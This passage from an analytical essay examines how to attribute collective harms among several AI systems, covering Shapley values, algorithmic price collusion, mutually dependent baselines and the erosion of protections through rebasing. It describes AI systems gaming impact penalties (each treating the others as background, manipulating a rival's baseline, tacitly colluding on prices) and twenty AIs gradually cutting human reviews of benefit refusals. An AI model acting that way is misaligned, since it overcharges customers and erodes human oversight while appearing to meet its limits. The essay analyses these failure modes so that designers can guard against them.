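For petrol this is ½ × 0 + ½ × 28 = 14, and for the recommenders it is ½ × 28 + ½ × 0 = 14.

The formula contains M(∅), the outcome with neither AI. A's and B's shares always add up to M(AB) − M(∅), the gap between the actual world and the world without any AI, because the outcomes with one AI cancel. When the two AIs are interchangeable, each share is exactly half that gap, regardless of the outcomes with one AI. If the margin without algorithms were really 90, the shares would rise from 14 to 19. The Shapley value therefore determines how to divide a change but not how large the change is. Assad and colleagues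 could estimate M(∅) because about 780 of their markets had no adopter, and they would have had no such markets if every station had adopted.

The calculation also grows quickly, because it requires an outcome for every possible combination of AIs. That is 2ⁿ worlds for n AIs, or more than a million for 20.

One can work out how far single removal will miss the true total. Define the *interaction* between the AIs as

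I = M(AB) − M(A) − M(B) + M(∅).

The single-removal charges add up to the true change plus I. For petrol, I = 28, so the charges come to 56. For the recommenders, I = −28, so they come to 0. For the two advertising systems, I = 0, so every method gives the same result. A designer needs to know only the sign of I to tell whether single removal charges too much or too little.

### Charges that steer

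A total of 56 for a rise of 28 looks like a mistake, but it is only a mistake if the purpose is to split a bill. Researchers who train teams of robots use single removal on purpose, under the name *difference rewards*. If G measures how well the whole team does and G₋ᵢ how well it would do without agent i, then agent i receives

Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ.

Agent i can't change G₋ᵢ, so any action that raises its own reward by 5 also raises the team's result by 5. A fixed share of the total would give it a weaker incentive to improve that result.

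Suppose each pricing algorithm saves its station 20 in staff time, and the higher margin counts only as a harm. With one adopter, margins don't change and the total is 20. With two, the total is 40 − 28 = 12, so a single adopter is best. Single removal would assign a second adopter the full harm of 28, more than the 20 it would gain, so it would not adopt. The Shapley value would assign it only 14, so it would adopt and the total would fall to 12.

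This result reverses for the recommenders. Suppose both are already running and each adds 6 in extra viewing. The total is 12 − 28 = −16, and switching both off would bring it to 0. Under single removal, neither has a reason to stop, because stopping alone would lose 6 and avoid none of the 28. Under the Shapley value, each is assigned half of the 28, which leaves it at −8. If one stops, the other is assigned all 28 and stops too.

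| Case | Best total | Total under single removal | Total under the Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Petrol algorithms | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| Recommenders, both running | 0 | −16 | 0 |

If neither recommender were running, single removal would prevent the harm by keeping both switched off, since the first to start would incur a penalty of 28. It can't undo the harm once both are running.

Economists use the same subtraction for group decisions. Under the *Clarke pivot rule*, which Edward Clarke proposed in 1971, each participant pays an amount equal to the loss their presence causes the others. Suppose a town is choosing between a northern bus route, worth 30 to Ann, and a southern one, worth 20 to Bob and 5 to Cem. The town picks the northern route because 30 is more than 25. Without Ann, it would have picked the southern route, worth 25 to Bob and Cem, so Ann pays 25. Bob and Cem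 pay nothing, because removing either leaves the decision unchanged. Under this rule, participants have no reason to lie about what a route is worth to them. If Ann exaggerates, her payment can change only if she wins a route that costs her more than it is worth to her.

If Dan joins and also values the northern route at 30, removing Ann no longer changes the decision, and neither does removing Dan. Both therefore pay nothing, even though Bob and Cem are still 25 worse off. Ann could get the same result without Dan by registering twice, which economists call false-name bidding. It is much easier for software than for people, because an operator can start a second copy of an AI in seconds.

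### Blame for a blocked corridor

In *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024) looked for a suitable penalty for side effects that robots cause only together. In their example, one robot carrying a large shelf down a narrow warehouse corridor bothers nobody, but several robots doing so block the corridor for human workers. Each robot's own model of its task leaves out this effect.

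In their method, called RECON, the robots first plan their tasks separately. A central monitor works out the joint penalty R for the combined plan. It then asks, for each robot, how low the penalty could have gone if that robot had changed only what it controls, such as the size of the shelf it carries. Call that lowest value Rᵢ, and let R\* be the largest penalty possible in the warehouse. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the blame for robot i is

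Bᵢ = R × bᵢ / Σb, where bᵢ = ½(R\* + R − Rᵢ).

The robots then plan again, still putting their tasks first, but using the blame as a penalty wherever they have a choice.

In the earlier examples, with R = R\* = 28, the formula gives 14 to each petrol algorithm and each recommender, the same as the Shapley value. It needs far fewer comparisons, but it can blame an AI that had no effect. Suppose a third AI is present at the petrol stations but doesn't affect margins. For this bystander, b = 14, while for each pricing algorithm b = 28. The formula then assigns 11.2 to each algorithm and 5.6 to the bystander, whereas the Shapley value would give the bystander nothing.

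Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three simulations: underwater robots carrying chemical samples near coral, a kitchen with rubbish bins, and the warehouse. It reduced the joint penalty more than the alternatives did, even when only half of the robots changed their plans. With 100 robots it took about 4 minutes in the underwater task and 205 in the kitchen, compared with 3 and 174 for difference rewards. They also ran two physical robots on a course where some side effects were unavoidable:

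| Method | Share of states with side effects |
| --- | --- |
| No attempt to avoid them | 40% |
| Difference rewards | 39% |
| Each robot treats the other as part of the environment | 47% |
| RECON with added learning | 10% |

The standard deviations are around 5 to 7 points, so only the last row clearly differs from the others. Part of that row's improvement came from a learning step that extended the blame to situations the robots had not yet met. The difference-reward version lacked this step, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from dividing blame differently.

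Their penalty formula shows why removing one robot at a time works poorly when there are many. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of robots, so an eleventh robot in the corridor adds little to it. With the simplest settings, ten robots produce a penalty of 2.40 and eleven produce 2.48. If each of the eleven is charged only for what its own removal would save, which is less than 0.09, the charges together cover only 39% of the penalty.

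RECON never simulates a world without any AI, but its monitor still needs the penalty for every arrangement, including which arrangements have a penalty of zero. The zero is easy to set in a warehouse, because an empty corridor is plainly unblocked, but setting it for a user's opinions means deciding what the user would have thought without the recommenders. RECON also needs a supervisor who can observe every robot and give each one a penalty, and rival companies have no such supervisor.

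### Harm that no single act makes worse

The recommenders' penalty of zero is an example of an old problem in moral philosophy. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined two people, X and Y, who shoot someone at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. If harming someone means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, neither X nor Y does harm, because the victim would have died anyway from the other's shot. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly.

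Parfit kept the counterfactual idea of harm but applied it to sets of acts. An act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. To keep innocent people out of the set, Parfit defined the group that does the harm as the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. For the two recommenders, that group is both of them. For the petrol stations, either algorithm alone could have prevented the harm, so removing just one is enough to detect it. If any one of ten recommenders would have shifted the user's view, the smallest group is all ten, and testing for the harm means estimating a world without any of them.

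Parfit also rejected splitting the harm into shares. Suppose it takes four people standing on a platform to save 100 trapped miners, and you are one of five people available. If you join, you can claim a quarter of the rescue, or 25 lives. If you leave the platform to the other four, you can save ten different people on your own. Someone who maximised their share would join, and ten people who could have been saved would die. The Shapley value leads to the same error, since dividing 100 lives among five interchangeable rescuers gives each of them 20, which is still more than ten. Single removal gives the right answer, because the other four would save the miners without you.

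In one reply to Parfit, Frank Jackson argued in 1987 that a group's action can be wrong even when no member's act is. A designer who accepts this needs another way to hold the group of AIs to account, because a penalty on any single AI won't reflect the wrong the group does.

Shelly Kagan argued in 2011 that an individual act usually has a chance of making the difference, and that this is enough to make it wrong. A shop that orders chickens in batches of 25 does not respond to most single purchases, but each one has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more. If recommender A assigns probability p to B running, A's expected effect on the user is 28(1 − p). For the petrol algorithm, it is 28p. Both equal 14 at p = ½, which matches the Shapley value even though nothing has been divided.

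But this works only while A is uncertain. Once A can see that B is running, p = 1 and the expected harm from the recommender is zero again. AI systems can often check whether others are running, and copies of one system can work out what the others will do. Julia Nefsky, replying to Kagan in the same year, also doubted that every collective harm has a trigger point. Opinions may shift so slightly that no single recommendation makes a noticeable difference, even though thousands together do.

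### When algorithms raise prices

Pricing has the most experiments on how often AIs combine like the petrol algorithms and how often like the recommenders. The answer there depends on how many sellers there are and which algorithms they use.

Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, put people and algorithms into the same simple market. Sixty simulated customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller and pay at most 4. The competitive price is 1. The algorithms used Q-learning, in which a program tries prices, records how profitable each one is in each situation, and gradually settles on the best. They trained against each other and stopped learning before they played against people. The table gives average prices, with each group of human players averaged over three repeated games.

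| Number of algorithms | Two sellers | Three sellers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two | 3.97 | 2.48 |
| Three | – | 2.26 |

With two sellers, the results resemble those of the petrol study. One algorithm makes no significant difference to the price, but two raise it almost to the maximum. The algorithm that Werner chose to play against people charges 4 if everyone charged 4 in the last round, punishes any departure by charging 1, and returns to 4 once everyone has charged 1. A human rival who never learns this pattern keeps triggering the punishment.

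With three sellers, the two baselines give opposite answers. Removing one algorithm raises the price by 0.22, which implies that each algorithm lowers prices, but removing all three lowers the price by 0.40, which implies that together they raise it. The 0.22 rise is well within the noise, so the sign of a single-removal estimate can be unreliable. The all-removal result is not stable either, because it depends on the sellers' experience. People averaged 1.57 in their first game and 2.40 by their third, slightly above the algorithms. The three algorithms therefore raise prices compared with beginners but not compared with experienced sellers, and "a market without AI" could contain either.

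Other results suggest that high prices require special conditions. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) compares several learning algorithms in markets with two sellers over 250,000 rounds. Prices rarely stayed above the competitive level unless both sellers ran the same version of upper confidence bound, a type of algorithm that favours prices whose payoff is still uncertain. The high prices also disappeared as the number of sellers grew, and the journal version concludes that people often overstate the risk of algorithmic collusion.

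Another doubt is whether pricing algorithms can learn fast enough. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that the Q-learners in the best-known simulations needed about a million steps to settle down, while German petrol prices changed about once an hour. At that rate, learning would take 114 years. The petrol margins rose within about a year, so the algorithms must have learned faster than those Q-learners or trained on past data first, as Clark and Ershov report commercial software does.

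People may also abandon an algorithm. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which many participants at first let an algorithm set their prices. Prices were higher when participants could not override the algorithm. In later games, use of the algorithm fell, and so did prices.

On the other side, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) proves that two pricing strategies can lead to near-monopoly prices even though neither contains a threat to punish a price cut, so an inspector who checked each algorithm separately for such threats would find none. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay found that when only some sellers adopt faster pricing technology, prices rise for all of them, according to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). The paper adds that research on algorithmic collusion has almost always given every firm the same algorithm. That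 leaves a large gap in the evidence, because most real markets probably contain a mixture.

### Copies of one policy

When two AIs run the same policy, nobody faces the choice of removing just one of them. A company that trains a recommender and sells it to 50 websites chooses one policy for all 50, and training it differently would have changed how every copy behaved. Copy removal measures the effect of that decision. If both petrol stations run one vendor's algorithm, or if the two recommenders are copies, the policy's charge is 28, counted once. In both cases the charge equals the true change, and running an extra copy no longer reduces it to zero.

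Copies should also be considered separately because some of the clearest price effects come from identical algorithms competing with each other. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Dorner (2021) thought it was too early to change the law to address collusion that separate systems learn on their own, but saw a more immediate problem in competitors handing their pricing to one central algorithm. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of pricing software, because the petrol data don't show whether two adopters in a market bought the same product.

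"The same policy" is hard to define. Two systems may share a base model but have different instructions, or differ by a small amount of later training. Separately trained systems can also end up behaving identically. Werner's 100 best-performing algorithms for two-seller markets all learned exactly the same strategy. Such systems would count as different policies under a definition based on code, but as one policy under a definition based on behaviour. The behavioural definition gives a better estimate of the strategy's effect on the market, but it would hold a company responsible for an unrelated company's product. For training, the code-based definition makes more sense, since a developer can change only its own policy.

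Copy removal does nothing for effects that involve different policies. If the two recommenders come from unrelated companies, each charge is zero again.

### The others as background

A *relative baseline* keeps the other AIs in the comparison world. Single removal keeps all of them, and copy removal keeps all except the agent's copies. A relative baseline is easier to measure than a world without any AI, and it makes an agent responsible only for what it can control. With two recommenders, neither operator can restore the user's earlier views by switching off its own system while the other is running, and an agent that behaved as if those views still held would be serving preferences the user no longer has.

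Including other AIs in the baseline discourages an AI from interfering with their work. An AI penalized for every difference from a world without any AI might try to reverse other systems' changes, including ones that people welcome.

The argument against including other AIs in the baseline is that every AI can then treat the others' effects as background at the same time. Suppose recommender B alone would have moved the user's view to 128. Recommender A takes 128 as the user's original view, tailors its suggestions to it, and collects the full reward. B does the same, treating A's effects as background. Each system's designers can truthfully report that their product passes the test, and neither product is held responsible for the 28-point shift.

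This can happen without bad faith or a faulty estimate, and adding AIs makes it worse. The charge is 28 with one recommender and zero with two or more. A company whose recommender faces a charge could launch a second, different one and reduce both charges to zero. Removing every system with the same owner from the baseline would prevent that, but honest competition could still produce the same result.

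The right baseline depends on the kind of effect, and the sign of the interaction between the AIs is a reasonable guide to which one to use. Where AIs do harm only in combination, as in the petrol markets, a relative baseline penalises each of them enough to make it withdraw. The penalties add up to more than the total harm, but this doesn't matter if the aim is to steer behaviour. Where each AI could do the harm alone, a relative baseline penalises them too little, so the designer needs at least a rough estimate of the world without the whole group, or a limit that all of the AIs share. Influence on opinions, tastes and habits probably belongs more often in this second category, because so many systems show similar things to the same people, but this is a guess, since the experiments with several AIs have mostly measured prices.

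Even where removing only one AI from the baseline is the right choice, the result depends on what the remaining AIs would do. Pricing algorithm B charges 4 against a copy of itself but often drops to 1 against a person, so a designer who removes A can't assume B's prices would stay the same. If B's behaviour also depends on a baseline that includes A, the designer needs each baseline to work out the other.

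## Do baselines that depend on other AIs lead to a regress?

Suppose two shops, A and B, let AIs set their prices, and each AI may charge slightly more than its baseline. A's designer uses B's price as the baseline, since B is the rest of the market, and B's designer uses A's price for the same reason. The *regress* is the resulting circle, in which A's baseline depends on B's price, which depends on B's baseline, which depends on A's price, which depends on A's baseline again.

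If each designer waits for the other to finish, neither can start, but they can solve both problems at once. Write A's price as p = f(q) and B's as q = g(p), where f and g are the two AIs' rules. A consistent price for A satisfies

p = f(g(p)).

Such a value is a *fixed point*, because applying both rules to it returns the same value. The designers need to know whether a fixed point exists, whether there is only one, and whether the AIs would reach it by repeatedly adjusting to each other.

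Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one solution if prices must stay within a fixed range and neither rule makes sudden jumps. If a rule does jump, there may be no solution. Suppose the only possible prices are 100 and 110, A copies B's last price, and B picks whichever price A didn't charge last. No pair of prices satisfies both rules, so the AIs cycle through all four pairs forever. Lamba and Zhuk (2022) note in *Pricing with algorithms* that two such algorithms choosing from a limited list of prices must end up at a fixed pair or in a cycle.

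A stronger condition settles all three questions. It holds if, whenever one AI changes its price, the other changes its own by at most a fixed fraction of that amount. There is then exactly one solution, and repeated adjustment converges to it from any starting point.

### How much anchor is enough

Let each AI follow the rule

p = (1 − w)c + wq + e.

Here c is an anchor, such as a dated record of the price before either AI started. The weight on the other AI's price is w, and e is the small allowance above the baseline. B uses the same rule with p and q exchanged, so at any solution the two prices are equal, and

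p = c + e/(1 − w).

With c = 100 and e = 1, the results are:

| Weight on the other AI, w | Common price | Each AI's baseline | Rounds needed to halve the distance to the solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 102 | 101 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 109 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 199 | 69 |
| 1 | None | None | Prices rise by 1 every round |

The allowance grows because any increase by A also raises A's own baseline, through B. When A charges 1 more, B's baseline rises by w, which raises A's baseline by w², and so on. The total is 1 + w + w² + …, or 1/(1 − w).

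At w = 1 the rules require each price to be 1 higher than the other, which is impossible. If the allowance is also zero, any common price is a solution, whether 100 or 5,000. The circularity is therefore harmless if the anchor is strong enough, but without an anchor the baselines don't determine a price. Even a unique solution isn't enough to protect anyone, because at w = 0.99 the price has doubled although each AI charges only 1 above its baseline.

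A designer could force a solution at w = 1 by capping prices at 1,000. Both AIs would raise their prices to the cap and keep them there, so the cap would be a poor substitute for the anchor.

The weights need not be equal. If A puts all its weight on B's price while B splits its weight evenly between A's price and the anchor, A's price settles at 104 and B's at 103. A's price then depends on the anchor only through B's. With more AIs, whether a solution exists depends on the total weight each puts on the others. If three AIs each put a weight of 0.5 on each of the other two, nothing is left for the anchor and there is no solution.

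Some methods for training language models already use an anchor of this kind. In one family, two models compete to write the answer people prefer, and training penalizes each for moving away from a frozen reference model. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recounts a proof that this game has exactly one equilibrium if the models can produce only the answers that the reference model can. Without the penalty, there may be many equilibria. For example, if people like two answers equally well, every mixture of the two is an equilibrium.

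### A textbook for $23.7 million

In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon each based their price for a book on the other's price, with no outside anchor. The biologist Michael Eisen recorded the case in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), which the AI Incident Database reproduces. The book was Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) gives the same figures, rounded.

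The product of the multipliers is

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684,

so every round raised both prices by almost 27%. The only solution to the two rules is a price of zero for both, and any positive price moves away from it.

Eisen inferred the pricing rules from the sellers' prices, and the recorded prices fit those rules closely. Profnath's price was $1,730,045.91 when Eisen's lab first looked. Applying the multipliers alternately from that price gives a bordeebook price of $3,536,674 two rounds later, and Eisen recorded $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds give about $23,698,700, within $50 of the recorded peak on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's then dropped to $134.97. If both sellers had kept the same rules, their prices would have returned to the peak after about 51 rounds.

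Each rule made some sense on its own. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own a copy and needed a markup because it would have to buy profnath's to fill an order. Each seller treated the other's price as a fact about the market.

Fifteen used copies were on sale from $35.54, which profnath could have used as an anchor. If it had set its price by giving equal weight to a fixed $35.54 and its usual undercutting price, its price would have settled at about $48.58 and the other seller's at about $61.73. Any weight above roughly 21% on the fixed price would have stopped the spiral, though a weight just above that would still have led to a very high price.

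### What would the others do without this AI?

In these examples, A's baseline uses the price that B actually charges. Strictly, single removal requires the price B would charge if A were absent, which changes the structure of the problem.

Suppose each AI may charge 1 more than the price that would prevail without it, and the price without any AI is 100. A single AI charges 101. If there are two, A's baseline is the world with only B, where the price is 101, so A charges 102, and so does B. With 20 AIs, the price is 120. Each baseline refers to a world with one fewer AI, so the definition isn't circular and the regress ends after 20 steps. But it ends at the world without any AI, and designers had hoped to avoid comparing against that world by removing only one AI at a time.

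Each step down also requires predicting how the remaining AIs would behave, and they might regroup. Game theorists study this with games in *partition function form*, in which the amount a group can earn depends on how the players outside it are organised. *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities* (Casajus, Funaki and Huettner, 2025) uses a market of four identical firms that choose how much to sell. Firms can form cartels, each of which acts as one seller. If there are m independent sellers and the highest price any customer would pay is 60 above cost, the equilibrium markup is 60/(m + 1).

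Let the four firms be AIs that currently compete separately, so the markup is 12. Then remove A:

| What the other three do | Markup without A | Effect of A's presence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compete separately | 15 | −3 |
| Two of them team up | 20 | −8 |
| All three act as one | 30 | −18 |

The estimate of A's effect varies sixfold depending on an assumption about a world that nobody can observe.

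The same assumption can also reverse a decision. If all four firms form a cartel, they earn 900 in total, or 225 each. A firm that leaves earns 144 if the cartel then breaks up completely, but 400 if the other three stay together, so it would stay in the first case and leave in the second. *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (2024) finds the same contrast in its own model. A cartel of all firms can always be stable if firms expect it to dissolve when one leaves. If they expect the rest to stay together, no division of the profits will keep every firm in the cartel once the number of firms is large enough.

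Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, list the main assumptions about outsiders that theorists have tried. Outsiders might do whatever hurts the departing group most, split up entirely, or all join together. One could also solve the smaller game among the outsiders first, which requires solving still smaller games, or derive expectations from axioms. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos instead let a group assign probabilities to the possible arrangements, and they accept that these beliefs may not match what the outsiders would do. They regard this as a rule of thumb for games with many players; even ten outsiders can be grouped in 115,975 ways.

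A designer who wants a single number could take a weighted average. In *Random partitions, potential, value, and externalities*, Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2024) favour weights based on imagining that players arrive one at a time and that each is equally likely to join any earlier arrival or stay alone. In the pricing example, those weights are 1/6 for three separate sellers, 1/2 for a pair and a single seller, and 1/3 for all three together, so the average markup is 22.5. The argument for these weights is based on their properties when dividing gains, such as giving nothing to a player who contributes nothing, so it isn't evidence about how pricing AIs would behave.

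"Removing" a player is ambiguous too. In Casajus and colleagues' method, a removed firm can no longer help form cartels but still sells in the market. The remaining three firms, acting as one, then earn 400, whereas they would earn 900 if the fourth firm had never existed. An AI's designer has to make a similar choice between a world in which A still operates in the background and one in which nobody deployed A.

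### Cutting the recursion off

The simplest way to stop a regress is to stop after a fixed number of steps. In the anchor model, the designer of A could start by assuming that B charges 100, work out A's response, work out B's response to that, and quit after k responses. The result is

100 + (1 − wᵏ)/(1 − w),

or 100 + k when w = 1.

| w | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | Full solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
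| 0.5 | 101 | 101.94 | 102.00 | 102 |
| 0.9 | 101 | 104.10 | 106.51 | 110 |
| 0.99 | 101 | 104.90 | 109.56 | 200 |
| 1 | 101 | 105 | 110 | None |

The cut-off hardly affects the answer when the anchor is strong, but largely determines it when the anchor is weak. At w = 1, the cut-off produces a precise-looking number even though no solution exists.

Stopping early may be welcome because it keeps the price near 100, with the starting guess acting as a second anchor with weight wᵏ. That helps only if the guess is good. If the designer instead starts from today's price of 150, the answer after five steps is 103.50 at w = 0.5 but 152.45 at w = 0.99.

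Cut-offs also make the AIs wrong about each other. If both stop after five steps at w = 0.9, each expects the other to charge 103.44, the four-step price, but both charge 104.10. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar flaw in methods that train an agent to allow for its effect on other agents' learning. These methods often assume that the other agents aren't doing the same.

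Another option is to end the regress at random. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) considers programs that can read each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In Oesterheld's solution, a program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. The simulated opponent may simulate the first program in turn, but eventually one of them cooperates outright and the chain ends.

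*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that this breaks down with three players. If ε = 0.1 and each program simulates both of the others whenever it doesn't stop, every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, and the process has at most a one in nine chance of finishing. The average number of new simulations must stay below 1 for the expected running time to be finite, just as the total weight on other AIs must stay below 1 in the anchor model. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, so that every branch stops by the same depth. To use this fix, rival companies' AIs would need a source of randomness they all trusted.

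In theory, agents can avoid cut-offs. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a large class of strategies whose users can hold consistent beliefs about one another, even when each takes into account what the others believe about it. The construction relies on a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that selects one fixed point and reveals it to all the players. A computer can approximate the oracle more and more closely, but cannot determine how close the approximation is. Meulemans and colleagues use the same device to show that idealised agents can consistently predict both one another and themselves.

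These results show that unlimited mutual prediction isn't contradictory, but they do little to help a designer choose a baseline. When there are several fixed points, the oracle's choice determines which one the agents expect, and it could as easily be a price of 5,000 as 100.

### Moving another AI's baseline on purpose

If B's baseline depends on A's price, A may be able to raise its own baseline through B. Suppose A's allowance rises from 1 to 2 while B's stays at 1. At w = 0.5, A's price rises by 1.33 and B's by 0.67. At w = 0.99, A's rises by 50.25 and B's by 49.75. B follows its rule throughout, but its higher price makes A's look normal. A strong anchor therefore reduces the reward for manipulation as well as the size of the allowance.

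Farquhar and colleagues' rule that an estimate of the baseline must not depend on the agent's own action, even indirectly, would forbid this. But any designer who uses B's current price breaks the rule, since that price already reflects what A charged earlier. To follow it, the designer would have to work out what B would charge if A had followed a default policy all along.

Lamba and Zhuk show how far one seller could deliberately influence another. In their model, each of two sellers chooses an algorithm that responds to the rival's price, and occasionally gets a chance to replace it. Suppose the only possible prices are a competitive one and a monopoly one, and A's algorithm always charges the competitive price. B does better to install an algorithm that matches A's price than one that also always charges the competitive price. Matching costs B nothing at first, because both sellers still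 charge the competitive price. When A can next replace its algorithm, its best reply is to install a matching algorithm too and open at the monopoly price. B's algorithm matches that price, and both sellers keep charging it.

When two algorithms match each other's prices, w = 1 and e = 0, so any common price is a solution, and the seller who moves last picks the one it prefers. For two standard forms of demand, the monopoly price is the only lasting outcome in this version of the model. With more than two possible prices, both sellers still earn more than they would under competition in every equilibrium that Lamba and Zhuk consider. The sellers never communicate, and a rule like "match the going price" would look innocent to most inspectors. But the model assumes two far-sighted sellers whose algorithms react much faster than the sellers can replace them, so it probably overstates the danger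 in a market with many sellers.

An agent can also influence others by committing to an action before they choose theirs. If A commits to a price of 150, B's rule sets B's price at 126 when w = 0.5 and at 146 when w = 0.9. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns of *commitment races*, in which several agents make commitments that may be incompatible. For example, two AIs might each set a high price first, expecting the other to adapt.

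### Markets live with mutual dependence

Economists might find this familiar. Shops have always set prices by looking at other shops. Game theorists call an equilibrium like those in the hiring market a *Nash equilibrium*, and it is a fixed point. The markup of 12 in the four-firm market is another example, since each firm's best choice there depends on what the others choose.

The reply is right that mutual dependence is no paradox, and that a designer who can write down the rules can often solve them. But the four-firm market has a solution of 12 because its anchors, costs and customers' willingness to pay, are fixed from outside. The booksellers' bots used neither, and kept raising the price of a book that hardly anyone would have bought. An AI that influences opinions or tastes may have no equivalent of a production cost to anchor it, so I expect weak anchors to be more common there than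 in pricing.

Even if an equilibrium exists, AIs also may not reach it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of Q-learning, which Werner's pricing algorithms used. Under modest conditions, Q-learning is certain to find the best policy when one agent learns alone, but it can cycle endlessly when several learn together. In some simple games, chaotic behaviour becomes the norm as the number of learning agents grows, although nobody seems to have seen this in today's most advanced systems.

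Real markets also get outside help. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while trading algorithms reacted to one another. Later studies concluded that the algorithms contributed to the crash but didn't cause it. A temporary halt in trading interrupted the loop, under a rule that did not depend on what the algorithms were doing.

Finally, an equilibrium describes what agents will do, but a baseline is supposed to help people judge that behavior. Lamba and Zhuk's two sellers are in equilibrium at the monopoly price, where customers pay too much. Using that equilibrium as the baseline would give both sellers a penalty of zero. To notice the overcharge, someone has to compare the price with a figure that the sellers' algorithms didn't produce, and not update that figure to match the market.

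## Can protections erode while every AI keeps to its baseline?

An outside figure protects people only while it stays fixed. Designers will often want to change it, because old records go out of date and current ones are easier to collect. *Rebasing* means replacing an old baseline with the current state of the world. It allows *erosion*, a large loss of protection that builds up through steps that were each acceptable against the baseline at the time.

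Suppose an official at a benefits office reviews every claim that the software wants to refuse. Reviews cost money, so the AI that manages the office has a reason to cut them. Its designers allow it to cut them by at most 1% a month, compared with the month before. After t months, the number of reviews per 100 refusals could be as low as

100 × 0.99ᵗ,

which is 30 after ten years. If the designers had compared every month with the first one, it would still be at least 99.

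If n AIs may each remove a share d of the remaining reviews every month, the number of reviews can fall to 100(1 − d)ⁿᵗ after t months. Suppose twenty AIs do work such as sorting claims, planning shifts and drafting budgets, and each may cut reviews by 0.1% a month. Each AI's limit is ten times as strict as the original rule, but together they can still reduce the number of reviews to 9 after ten years.

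| Rule | Fewest reviews per 100 refusals after ten years |
| --- | --- |
| One AI, at most 1% below the first month | 99 |
| One AI, at most 1% below the previous year | 90 |
| One AI, at most 1% below the average of the last 12 months | 83 |
| One AI, at most 1% below the previous month | 30 |
| Twenty AIs, each removing at most 1 review per 100 in total | 80 |
| Twenty AIs, each removing at most 0.1% a month | 9 |

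Protections can erode in three ways, which the last row partly combines. One is resetting the baseline over time, where the damage depends on how often the baseline moves and how far it moves each time. Another is giving each AI its own allowance. If each may remove one review, twenty AIs can remove 20 even if the baseline never moves, and a hundred could remove them all.

Finally, an AI may learn its baseline from data that AI has already shaped, so the baseline can shift without anyone deciding to rebase. The designers might tell the AI to stay within 1% of "normal" and let it estimate normal from the last 12 months of records, as in the row that ends at 83. A longer window slows the loss but doesn't stop it. Learned baselines can also make temporary losses permanent. If a strike halves the number of reviews for a year, an AI trained on that year's records will treat 50 as normal, even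 if its own allowance is zero.

These figures are worst cases. An AI may not use its whole allowance, and managers may restore some reviews. But an AI rewarded for saving money has a reason to use all of it, and monthly audits would probably miss the loss. If the office refuses 2,000 claims a month and reviews each with a probability of 90%, about 1,800 get a review. One AI's monthly allowance is then about two reviews, while the total typically varies by about 13 through chance. To keep at least 90 reviews per 100 refusals for ten years, the designers would have to limit each of the twenty AIs to about 0.0044% a month, or one review in 23,000.

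### Fisheries and dams

The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described the same problem among scientists in 1995. Each generation of researchers took the fish stocks they saw early in their careers as the baseline and measured later declines against it. When the next generation started work, stocks were lower, and that lower level became the new baseline. Pauly called this *shifting baseline syndrome*.

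Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested the idea in 2005 by interviewing 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. When asked which species had once been abundant and were now depleted, old fishers named five times as many as young ones. Old fishers had also caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common.

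Age differences alone don't prove the syndrome, since older people have had longer to see things decline and may exaggerate the past. Sarah Papworth and colleagues argued in 2009 that a test needs independent evidence that the environment changed, and that people's accounts of the change must fit that evidence. They also distinguished *generational amnesia*, where young people never learn what came before, from *personal amnesia*, where people forget what they saw themselves. They found signs of both by comparing Yorkshire villagers' beliefs about local birds with survey records.

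An AI trained only on recent records is in much the same position as a young fisher. It could be given older records, but only if somebody kept them.

One legal precedent is *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2008), in which the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled on dams in the Columbia and Snake rivers. The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to ensure that their actions are not likely to jeopardise a protected species' survival. In 2000, the fisheries agency found that running the dams as proposed would jeopardise eight kinds of salmon and steelhead. In 2004, it considered a new plan and found no jeopardy to any of the thirteen protected kinds, although it pointed to no improvement in their condition.

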